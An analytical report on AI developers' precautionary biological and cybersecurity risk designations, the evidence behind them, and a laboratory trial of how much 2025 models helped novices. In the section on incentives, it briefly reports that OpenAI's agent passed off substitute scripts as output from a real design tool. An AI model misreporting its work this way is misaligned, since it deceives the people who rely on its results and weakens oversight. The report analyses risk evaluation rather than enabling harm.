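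In June, a month before the designation, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told reporters that the company expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach the High level, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) and a follow-up report by Fortune (2025). Readers of these reports would have learned little more from the designation itself.

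The evidence does not show how much each factor contributed, but the July decision probably had more to do with OpenAI's growing caution about uncertain results than with the agent's new capabilities. The designation would be stronger evidence of danger if OpenAI had made it before its safeguards were ready and delayed the launch as a result, because the company would have sacrificed a lot to make it.

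### What a designation costs

A designation costs money and annoys some customers, which gives developers a reason to understate the danger. Anthropic's classifiers use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate requests. The company had 5.2% of its staff working in security and related roles, and employees who needed access to model weights had to justify each request and get a second person's approval.

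OpenAI trains its models to give the public only high-level help with sensitive biology, even though many of the people asking are legitimate scientists. In a June post, the company warned that a High designation could mean delaying a release, limiting who can use a model, or turning off features, "even if it disappoints users".

Ho and Berg had raised the possibility of such under-reporting. Lovely quotes a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company who told him in 2024 that voluntary rules work only until competitive pressure takes over. He also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days.

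OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. The clause doesn't change the capability threshold, but it could make a designation less burdensome, because OpenAI would not always have to keep safeguards that a less careful competitor had made largely pointless.

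### What a designation may bring

A warning that a model might help make a weapon can also benefit its developer, because it signals to customers and investors that the model is powerful. OpenAI's June announcement drew headlines before any model had reached High. Fortune described High as OpenAI's "highest risk tier", although Critical is above it.

Developers may also gain political influence. Anthropic says in its policy that it hopes to set an industry standard and offer insights for regulation. OpenAI used its June post to call for stronger screening of DNA orders and to argue that AI and biosecurity would offer opportunities for new companies. These aims are not improper, but they give companies a reason to draw attention to a danger.

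Some critics think AI companies issue such warnings mainly for commercial advantage. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would favour it over its competitors. A month later, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said the company was scaring people with dubious studies so that regulation would shut out openly available models. Neither was discussing the tests of Claude Opus 4, as Sacks was attacking the company's warnings in general and LeCun was responding to a report on cyberattacks. When Boaz Barak of OpenAI defended the July decision, he acknowledged a different doubt, that some people think the biological risk is not real because models only repeat what a search could find.

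Praise from biosecurity specialists is another possible reward. Teran, in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, an article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, commended OpenAI for classifying the system as High "even without definitive evidence of risk" and called this kind of precaution essential. She was less sure about the safeguards, asking how well they would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers who need fuller access, and how quickly it could stop someone who was misusing the system. Her praise is for acting early, so it would be just as deserved if the model turned out to be harmless.

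The headlines support the marketing explanation better than the companies' own documents do. Both companies said they had not shown that their models posed the biological risk, and they published results that made the models look less impressive. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 was no better than its predecessor on questions about biological weapons, and OpenAI reported that its agent had passed off substitute scripts as the output of a real design tool. A company that only wanted to advertise a powerful model would have had little reason to include either result. Still, a company can report its tests honestly and enjoy the publicity, and a wish for publicity could affect close decisions without affecting the data.

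### Claude Sonnet 4 and the cybersecurity rating

Anthropic and OpenAI each declined to make a further designation on the day they made these ones, which provides a rough check on these explanations. Anthropic kept Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 although the safeguards were ready, so readiness alone does not explain the Opus 4 decision.

This comparison is of limited use because Anthropic's advance decision covered only its most advanced model. A company that had resolved to protect only its flagship would have made the same choices. The comparison does show that Anthropic was willing to say that a new model fell short of the threshold.

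Anthropic wrote in the system card that Sonnet 4's improvements "remained below" the ASL-3 thresholds of concern, but in the activation report that they "did not approach" them. The first claim is easier to defend because Sonnet 4's scores on the long virology tasks were inconclusive.

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, but rated it below High in cybersecurity. If OpenAI had wanted as many alarming headlines as possible, it could have taken the same precaution in both areas. The simplest explanation for the difference is that the agent was further from the threshold in cybersecurity, as its test results suggest.

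But a cybersecurity designation would also have required more safeguards. Under the framework, a model with High capability in either area needs security controls and safeguards against misuse. For High capability in cybersecurity, OpenAI must also protect against a misaligned model, one that causes harm on its own initiative, before using the model widely inside the company. OpenAI had spent the previous months building and testing biological safeguards, so by July a precautionary designation in biology required relatively little extra work. The cybersecurity rating therefore makes it less likely that OpenAI was exaggerating every risk, but it cannot show how much the work of adding safeguards influenced the decision.

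### Developers that published no tests

The absence of a designation means much less when a developer has published no tests. In June 2025, Ho and Berg knew of no published biology tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

The invented example with 1,000 models shows how much this matters. When a precautionary developer tested all of them, the chance that an undesignated model was dangerous fell from 20% to 3%. Now suppose that developers who run no tests made half of the models:

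| | Dangerous | Harmless | Chance of danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tested and not designated | 5 | 160 | 3% |
| Never tested | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| All models without a designation | 105 | 560 | 16% |

Someone who saw only a list of models without designations would estimate a 16% chance that a given model was dangerous, only slightly below the initial 20%. Most of the dangerous models on the list would come from developers who had never checked for danger.

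A developer may test its models without publishing the results, in which case its staff know more than outsiders do. Outsiders should still barely change their estimate, unless they have some reason to think the developer would have announced a worrying result. OpenAI's clause about rivals has the same problem, because it is hard to confirm rigorously that a competitor's model has reached High when the competitor publishes no evidence about it.

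Ho and Berg's finding describes June 2025 and may not hold for later models. For example, xAI's August 2025 model card for Grok 4 included scores on biology tests. Outsiders can use such scores to compare models, but the scores support a clearance only if the developer also says what score would have worried it and whether it tested a version without refusals.

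## What did later studies show about the help that 2025 models gave novices?

The best later evidence comes from a laboratory trial in the summer of 2025. Novices with the leading AI models completed a demanding set of biology tasks no more often than novices with only the internet. Few people in either group succeeded, so the models could still have doubled the success rate, but a much larger effect is unlikely. Studies in which people wrote plans or solved problems on a computer found bigger gains. Anthropic's later statements leave open whether Claude Opus 4 crossed the CBRN-3 threshold.

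### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a randomised controlled trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

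Participants worked alone for 39 sessions of four hours each. The researchers gave them a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it. Participants had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked.

The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they stand in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The study also included a warm-up task in handling small volumes of liquid and a final task in measuring RNA.

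The models included Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 became available on day 28 of the 39-day trial and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial avoided the main weakness of OpenAI's quiz, where safeguards could have hidden some of the model's knowledge. But participants switched freely between models, so the results apply to the mid-2025 generation as a whole, not to Claude Opus 4 in particular. Hong and colleagues do not name ChatGPT agent among the models added during the trial.

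The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the people judging the samples did not know which group each came from. The researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial ended, but before they learned who had used models. Two funders, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum (a body of the major AI developers), each had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication. The funders commented on the design but had no authority over it.

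### What the trial found

Four of the 77 people who could use models completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who could not. Active Site's summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives the success rates on individual tasks.

| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handling liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
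| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The models seem to have helped most with growing cells. The 14-point gap narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), but the group with models succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was 17 points (p = 0.025).

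That last result could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues tested four individual tasks, and if models had no effect on any of them, four independent tests at the 5% level would still produce at least one false positive about 19% of the time. Counting only regular attenders could also bias the comparison, despite random assignment, because people may have dropped out for reasons connected with the help they got. The two groups lost similar numbers, 13 with models and 12 without, so this bias is probably small.

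Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with AI models did better on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate experiments would be. Someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already completed the first four, so a small early lead shows up again at every later step. In a statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps, the estimated probability that AI helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

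After seeing how few people had succeeded, the researchers designed a further analysis that combined all five tasks. They estimated that models make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no help and a doubling. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

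### How much the trial rules out

The tasks proved much harder than Hong and colleagues had expected. They chose the number of participants on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would finish the core tasks. Only 6.6% of the internet group did. At that rate, they calculated, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate to about 12%.

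The result is still evidence, because some true effects would produce it much more often than others. Of the nine people who completed the core tasks, four had used models. If models made success five times as likely, about 84% of successes should have come from people who used them, and a split of four to five would be very rare. The table gives the approximate chance of exactly that split for several true effects, assuming that successes are independent.

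| True effect of models on success | Expected share of successes in the group with models | Chance that four of nine successes come from that group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 24% |
| 1.42× | 59% | 18% |
| 2× | 67% | 10% |
| 3.2× | 76% | 3% |
| 5× | 84% | 0.7% |

The earlier invented example compared a harmless model with an uplift of 2× and a dangerous one with 3.2×. In that example, a "not ruled out" verdict from a planning trial with nine people per group left a 30% chance that the model was dangerous. The laboratory result is about a third as likely with the dangerous model as with the harmless one, so it would lower that chance to about 12%. The effect on a real estimate would be smaller, because success at these tasks is only a proxy for what the thresholds describe.

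Anthropic's own limit of 2.8× leads to a similar conclusion. Anthropic derived it for real-world trials, which the laboratory trial resembles more closely than a test of written plans does. Both intervals from the combined analysis end below 2.8×. If Anthropic required only that the whole interval fall below the limit, the results of this trial would be enough to clear the models, whereas the results of the planning trial were not enough to clear Claude Opus 4.

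There are good reasons not to treat the result as proof that the models are safe. The researchers chose the combined analysis after the fact. They supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and they simplified the DNA task. The virus was also easier to make than a dangerous one such as influenza. Small gains may also multiply over a long project. If the three core tasks were independent and models gave a 1.42× uplift on each, the combined uplift would be 1.42³, or about 2.9×. The estimate for the three tasks together was much lower, but a real weapons project would have many more stages.

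Hong and colleagues accept most of these limits, and warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. An average also gives little information about the most capable or persistent novice, who was the main worry of the experts who tested ChatGPT agent. The researchers compared participants by prior biology experience, reasoning ability and experience with AI, and found no group that benefited more than others. They could do this only for growing cells, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks.

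### Bigger gains on paper and on screen

Studies without laboratory work have found larger effects. In Anthropic's planning trial, novices with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet, on several sets of biology problems that can be done at a computer. The novices with models consistently did better, according to Scale Labs, which ran the study with SecureBio and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley. On several of the tests, the novices with models also beat trained experts.

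Anthropic has since tested whether Claude Opus 4.5, which it released in November 2025, helped experts plan the synthesis of a difficult virus. It judged the model "meaningfully more helpful" than earlier ones, with much higher scores and fewer critical errors. The plans still contained errors that would have made them fail, and the result stayed below the threshold for ruling out ASL-4. The trial concerned help to state programmes, so it does not show how much the model helps novices.

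One reason models could improve written work much more than laboratory work is that a rubric gives marks for each correct part of a plan, while an experiment succeeds only if every necessary step works. If a novice gets five of ten necessary steps right without a model and eight right with one, the plan's score rises from 50% to 80%, but the experiment fails either way. This matches Anthropic's planning trial, where the groups with models made fewer critical mistakes but every plan still contained at least one.

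The control groups also had different chances to catch up. Anthropic's participants had up to two days and never found out whether their plans would work. Active Site's had eight weeks, so they could see an experiment fail, look for the reason and try again. In the laboratory, people with models first requested materials sooner but asked for the correct ones about as often as the internet group, so a model may save time early on without giving a lasting advantage.

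A model can also write much of a plan, but someone in a laboratory has to judge whether cells look healthy and keep them free of contamination. Video may teach these skills better than text. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. By week eight, the group with models thought they were less helpful than it had in week two, while the internet group had become more convinced that models would have helped.

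Novices may also have used the models badly. All 153 participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, which could have helped them diagnose problems. Hong and colleagues found that heavier users were not significantly more successful at growing cells, but the interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.71 to 2.73, so it does not exclude a substantial benefit. Struggling participants may also have asked more questions, which would hide any benefit of asking.

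*From Protocol to Pipette (2026)*, a commentary by a University of Virginia researcher, calls the laboratory and computer studies the most rigorous attempts yet to ground the debate about AI and biological risk in evidence. Their results are compatible because the computer study measures whether a model can supply answers to a novice, while the laboratory trial measures whether the novice can turn such answers into a working experiment. The laboratory trial is more directly relevant to Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds because both concern help that gets someone to an actual weapon.

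### Did the novices lack skill or good advice?

The low success rate seemed to support the view that tacit knowledge is the main barrier. Shortly before, Brent and McKelvey (2025) had argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier. One of their examples is a Norwegian extremist who taught himself the chemistry needed to make an explosive. This case shows that people can teach themselves such skills, but not how often they fail, and it involves chemistry rather than biology.

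The trial partly supports each side. Experts had expected growing cells to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the internet group managed it with no teacher and no AI. More than 80% of each group failed to assemble DNA, which depends more on choosing the right components.

A later reanalysis suggests that much of that failure happened before the lab work began. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, November 2026) reports work by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND on the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. It counted how many people in the group with models had chosen a combination of DNA pieces that could work.

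The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many of them had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what each person used in their last attempt and got a much lower figure.

| Stage of the DNA task, group with models | People |
| --- | --- |
| Began the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
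| Used a correct combination of pieces | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Produced the correct result | 12 |

On the original count, 12 of the 56 people who had chosen the right pieces succeeded (21%), which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. On the new count, 12 of 29 did (41%). Choosing the pieces is a purely computational problem, and a model should be able to help with it if the user provides enough information. But in the transcripts, the models often gave wrong advice.

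The 41% figure has limits, some of which Rodriguez and colleagues point out. People who chose the wrong pieces might have failed at the bench anyway, and those who chose correctly may have been more able or more careful. The models' mistakes also do not explain why the two groups did about equally well, since the internet group used no model and still succeeded only 18% of the time. SecureBio has a stake in the debate because it created one of the benchmarks that the trial suggests may overstate practical help.

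Even so, the reanalysis changes what the trial implies about the designations. If the models gave bad advice on a problem they could have solved without any laboratory skill, the mid-2025 generation was less capable than its benchmark scores suggested and less likely to have met either threshold. But newer models can quickly overcome that weakness. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better, and they expect that a new trial could find greater uplift. Nobody has yet shown that novices would turn the better answers into finished experiments.

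### The result surprised most experts

Many specialists had shared the companies' suspicion. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people who did not yet know the trial's main result to predict it. They were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of accurate predictions.

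| Median prediction for the core tasks | Models and internet | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists' predictions were furthest from the results for both groups, so they mainly overestimated novices in general. The superforecasters were close on the internet group but expected models to double the success rate. The median predictions across all forecasters imply an uplift of about 2.3×, which is substantial but would have been within Anthropic's 2.8× limit.

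After seeing the results, 65 of the forecasters re-estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, with 26 lowering their estimate, 30 leaving it unchanged and nine raising it. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of people with models and 5% of people without them succeeded, they gave a median of 0.7%.

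These predictions are relevant to whether the designations were reasonable when the companies made them. In May and July 2025 nobody had run a trial of this size, and most specialists would have expected one to find substantial help. Assuming that the models might help was therefore in line with expert opinion, even though the trial's result later suggested otherwise.

### Criticism and replies

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, discussed its weaknesses in a post for METR (2026), where he works. He thinks the result should lower estimates of the current risk somewhat, but that such trials may understate what a model can do in the real world. One reason is that novices take time to learn how to get the best from a model, and another is that outside developers may need months to build tools that make it more useful. He also says researchers do not yet know whether such trials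 overstate or understate real effects.

The trial covered only one threat, a novice who uses AI to do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't do. Critics say that trained biologists matter more, because AI may help them reach dangerous abilities first. Righetti agrees that researchers should start testing how much AI helps experts now, though such trials are harder to design. The objection matters little for the 2025 designations, because CBRN-3 and High capability both refer to people with basic training.

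Timing is a more serious problem. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the trial began in June, and the results came out in February 2026, almost nine months after the release. Four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running. According to METR, developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, so no such trial could have informed the launch decision. The delay also makes the trial a weak guide to the models people use when the results appear.

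Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests that developers run on every model. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million he gives as the cost of creating LAB-Bench, and he considers the shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. The plan works only if a company can strengthen its safeguards after release. If it has published the model's weights, anyone can keep using the unprotected version.

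He also argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows they are necessary, since good safeguards take months to develop. This argument does not depend on the trial finding any uplift, and it is close to Anthropic's reason for preparing ASL-3 protections early.

### Did Anthropic settle the question of Claude Opus 4?

Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 while it was still evaluating whether the model needed them. In later statements, it neither ruled out that the model had crossed the threshold nor concluded that it had. In a post on why it takes biological risk seriously, Anthropic repeated that the decision was precautionary and that it could "no longer confidently rule out" the model's ability to help people with basic scientific training.

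Anthropic sounded firmer in places about Claude Opus 4.5, writing that it had applied ASL-3 protections "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities". The model scored 0.845 and 0.912 on the two long virology tasks, both above the 0.80 threshold that counts as evidence for ruling a model in. Claude Opus 4 had exceeded that threshold on only one of them.

But according to the same system card, even a rule-in score does not settle the matter, because Anthropic's leaders weigh all the evidence. Anthropic was still unsure how much hands-on skill matters compared with theoretical knowledge, and it had funded longer studies to find out. Its list of ASL-3 tests for the model included no trial with novices. By then the company's published trials with people had moved on to the higher threshold, and its regular tests could no longer answer the question about novices.

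The laboratory trial did not settle the question for Anthropic. The company wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a post about rewriting its policy, that it had supported the trial but that the results "remain ambiguous", partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. It published the post on 24 February, six days after the date on the trial's paper.

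Anthropic said it had expected a model to clearly cross one of its thresholds at some point, which would give the company evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead it found the thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it. In biology, for example, its models now passed most of the quick tests, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not strong evidence of high risk either.

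Anthropic concluded from this that one company could apply safeguards under uncertainty, but that its own doubts gave it a weak case for asking others to do the same. Its new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy also requires regular reports on the overall level of risk, which some outside experts will review.

The current policy replaces CBRN-3 with a threshold called CB-1, which concerns whether a model can substantially help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it would "treat" Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 as meeting CB-1. It ran only automated tests related to that threshold on Haiku 5.5, because the model was less capable than its leading ones. Anthropic now applies these protections even to its smallest new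 model, so it has little practical reason to decide now whether Claude Opus 4 needed them.

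## What can a record of designations say about offence and defence?

Putting Anthropic's and OpenAI's designations in date order does not show how fast AI is becoming dangerous, because a precautionary designation gives only the earliest date at which a model could have crossed a threshold. In 2026 OpenAI, like Anthropic, extended its biological safeguards to the fast models that answer everyday questions, and when a company designates nearly every new model, outsiders learn very little from one more designation. Each designation also switches on protections, so someone counting carelessly can record the same event as a gain for both attackers and defenders.

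### Designations after July 2025

The table lists the main designations after ChatGPT agent, along with one model that Anthropic cleared.

| Date | Model | Threshold | Developer's verdict | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | gpt-5-thinking | High, biology | Treated as High, no definitive evidence | Precautionary |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | CBRN-3 | Same protections as Claude Opus 4 | Precautionary, carried over |
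| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | CBRN-3 | Cannot clearly rule out | Precautionary |
| October 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | CBRN-3 | Ruled out | Cleared |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cybersecurity | Treated as High | Precautionary |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | High, biology and cybersecurity | Treated as High | Precautionary |
| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Cannot rule out | Precautionary |
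| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Reached | Finding |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-1 | Treated as reached | Precautionary |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-2 | Not reached | Cleared |
| October 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | CB-1 | Treated as reached | Precautionary |

OpenAI released GPT-5 three weeks after ChatGPT agent and justified the designation in the same words. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) applies the designation to gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons before it answers. The product also contains a faster model, gpt-5-main, and a router that chooses between them, so a list of designated products would differ from a list of designated models.

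Anthropic had little new evidence for its next designation. According to its *System Card Addendum* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 was not "notably more capable" than Claude Opus 4, so the policy required no further tests and Anthropic kept the earlier precaution. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic repeated its May 2025 wording that it could not clearly rule out ASL-3 risks. A month later it ruled them out for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that scored below Claude Sonnet 4 in most categories.

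The cybersecurity entries began in February 2026, when OpenAI first treated a coding model as High in that area, as a precaution (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). In May, the much lighter GPT-5.5 Instant became the first model in the company's Instant series to count as High in either area (*GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, 2026). OpenAI based the cybersecurity decision on tests at a very high reasoning effort, meaning that the model did a great deal of computation before answering, but released it at a low one. Even at the higher setting, GPT-5.5 Instant scored below the larger GPT-5.5 Thinking.

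Some of Anthropic's statements are hard to classify. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote of Claude Sonnet 5, "We think it is capable of significantly helping" people with basic training to produce known weapons, which sounds like a finding. In July it wrote of the stronger Claude Opus 5 that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether *any* model passes that threshold, and it repeated this doubt in September. The more cautious statement is the better guide because it came later and covers all the models.

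The table leaves out Google, xAI and other developers because they set their own thresholds and choose their own tests, so including their announcements would mix different kinds of events. If a company publishes no tests, its silence is not evidence that its models are safe.

### From CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 to CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic also changed its thresholds during this period, so entries from 2025 and 2026 do not always refer to the same ones. According to its policy history, Anthropic added the CBRN-4 threshold, which covers help to moderately resourced state programmes, on 31 March 2025. Less than two months later, the company ruled out that Claude Opus 4 had reached this threshold.

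Version 3.0 of the policy took effect in February 2026, and in April the company began assessing models against two new threat models. CB-1, the successor to CBRN-3, covers only chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and drops radiological and nuclear weapons.

CB-2 differs more from its predecessor, CBRN-4, which described an attacker, the state programme. In its April 2026 entry for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic defined CB-2 in terms of significant help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and damage far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic also calls CB-2 the threshold for *novel* weapons, so a model could be very useful to a state that wants to make a known agent and still fall short of it.

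The definition changed again within weeks. Anthropic says version 3.3 of the policy, effective 26 May 2026, "revises" the threshold to follow the threat more closely. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a summary by a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports that a model now meets the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. It adds that Anthropic considers this a clarification, not a change of substance. The summary draws on the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published two days after the new version took effect.

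The new wording seems harder to meet, whatever Anthropic calls it. A model that saved an expert team months of work without replacing any of its members could satisfy the April definition but probably not the May one. This difference mattered two weeks after the revision, when Anthropic wrote in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it did not cross CB-2. Anthropic called this judgement much less clear than those for earlier models.

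It is uncertain whether Mythos 5 would have reached CB-2 as Anthropic defined it in April. The definitions differ on whether attackers are "well-resourced" or "moderately resourced", and the older one also required exceptional damage. Claude Opus 4.7 in April and Mythos 5 in June were both judged not to have reached CB-2, but under different definitions, so the two results can't be read as a trend.

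The label for the safeguards has changed too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, has no chapter on AI Safety Levels, only an appendix of notes on them. Anthropic still describes the protections on Claude Opus 5.5 as ASL-3, but for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 it says only that they have the same protections as Claude Opus 5. Someone who searched the company's model summaries for "ASL-3" would wrongly conclude that it had stopped designating its smaller models, at a time when it was designating all of them.

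### When every new model is designated

Anthropic's public model report lists 16 models released between August 2025 and October 2026, starting with Claude Opus 4.1, if versions that differ only in their safeguards count as one. Anthropic gave ASL-3 protections or an equivalent to all of them except Claude Haiku 4.5. Its successor, Claude Haiku 5.5, received them.

The lower threshold therefore no longer distinguishes one new Anthropic model from another. Someone who always predicted that the next model would get the designation would have been right 15 times out of 16 without looking at any test results. Saturated benchmarks have the same problem, but here it affects the company's overall verdict.

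The evidence behind each designation has also become thinner. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic relied on automated tests and a comparison with Claude Opus 4.6. By September, it justified the protections on Claude Opus 5.5 on the grounds that the model was about as capable as previous ones it had "conservatively treated" as able to help novices. That comparison rests on earlier precautions, the first of which was the decision on Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic never confirmed. Fifteen designations of this kind therefore provide far fewer than fifteen independent pieces of evidence.

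This leaves the upper threshold, CB-2, to distinguish between models. So far it hasn't, because Anthropic has not reported that any of the 16 reached it, and a threshold that gives the same result for every model cannot rank them. CB-2 will become informative when Anthropic first reports that a model has reached it, provided that the company's tests can still support the conclusion that earlier models fall below it.

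That condition is already becoming harder to meet. Anthropic warned in November 2025 that a clear rule-out of the next biological threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime". The same problem arose in its evaluation of automated AI research, where Claude Opus 4.6 reached the maximum on most of the tests meant to rule out the next threshold. The company therefore asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could replace an entry-level colleague, and none believed that it could within three months. In its policy history, Anthropic acknowledged that such assessments were more subjective than it would like. Although it believed the model was below the threshold, it decided to meet the threshold's requirements.

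The CB-2 assessment now relies mostly on expert red-teaming. Claude Opus 5.5 matched Claude Mythos 5.1 across the company's evaluations, but the experts found that it struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers because it had relied on their abstracts, and made scientific errors that users from other fields did not notice. Readers can learn much more about Claude Opus 5.5 from these findings than from its CB-1 label, though the findings are opinions that other experts might not share.

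The safeguards distinguish between models more finely than the label does. Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 have a broader set of biological restrictions, which also limit research that could be used for good or harm, while Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 have a narrower set. Anthropic treats all six as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, but its choice of safeguards shows that it considers some more worrying than others. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 5.5 was well below Claude Opus 5.5 at the skills needed for new weapons.

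Even after a designation becomes routine for the most capable models, it is still informative when a company first applies it to another class of models. Anthropic ruled out ASL-3 for its small model in October 2025 and treated the next small model as having reached CB-1 a year later. OpenAI took ten months to extend its biology designation from ChatGPT agent to the Instant series. Both changes are consistent with cheap, fast models catching up with the previous year's best, but they don't prove it, because both companies also became more willing to designate models over the same period. In Anthropic's four automated CB-1 tests, Claude Haiku 5.5 at least matched Claude Sonnet 5 but fell short of Claude Opus 5.

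### How "cannot rule out" became a finding

GPT-6 Astra is the only case in the table where a precautionary statement was followed by a finding that the model had reached the threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached Critical capability in cybersecurity, and paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named it the company's first model at the Critical level.

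The change could have several causes. If OpenAI had finished more tests on the same model, Astra already had the capability on 7 August and the danger did not grow in between. If the company had continued to train the model, the capability could have appeared during those weeks. The model and the evidence may also have changed little, and OpenAI may have become willing to accept a conclusion it had resisted before.

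Further training seems the least likely explanation, since OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks around that time. Outsiders would find it hard to tell the other two explanations apart. A company's willingness to announce a finding may also depend on whether its safeguards are ready, and OpenAI began to release Astra two days after it designated the model Critical.

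Developers can resolve questions about cyber capability quickly because they can build a copy of a real network, let the model attack it and see whether the attack works. A successful attack demonstrates the capability directly, although on a simulated target. Nobody can do the same for a biological weapon. The best substitute, the laboratory trial with novices, took months and still left Anthropic without a clear answer.

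Astra therefore shows that "cannot rule out" can be an early warning, but it is weak evidence that the biological designations of 2025 were early warnings too. Anthropic has not reached a verdict on Claude Opus 4, and in September 2026, 16 months after the designation, the company still doubted whether it could say that any model had crossed the equivalent threshold.

### What a verdict says about dates

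Suppose someone wants to know when AI models first became able to give a novice significant help with a biological weapon. The verdicts can only narrow the range of possible dates:

- "Ruled out" means that the developer's models had not crossed the threshold by the time it released that one, if the verdict is right. The crossing came later, or hasn't happened yet.
- "Not ruled out" adds no limit at all. The model may have crossed, or the crossing may lie years ahead.
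- "Demonstrated" means that the crossing had happened by then. It sets the latest possible date.

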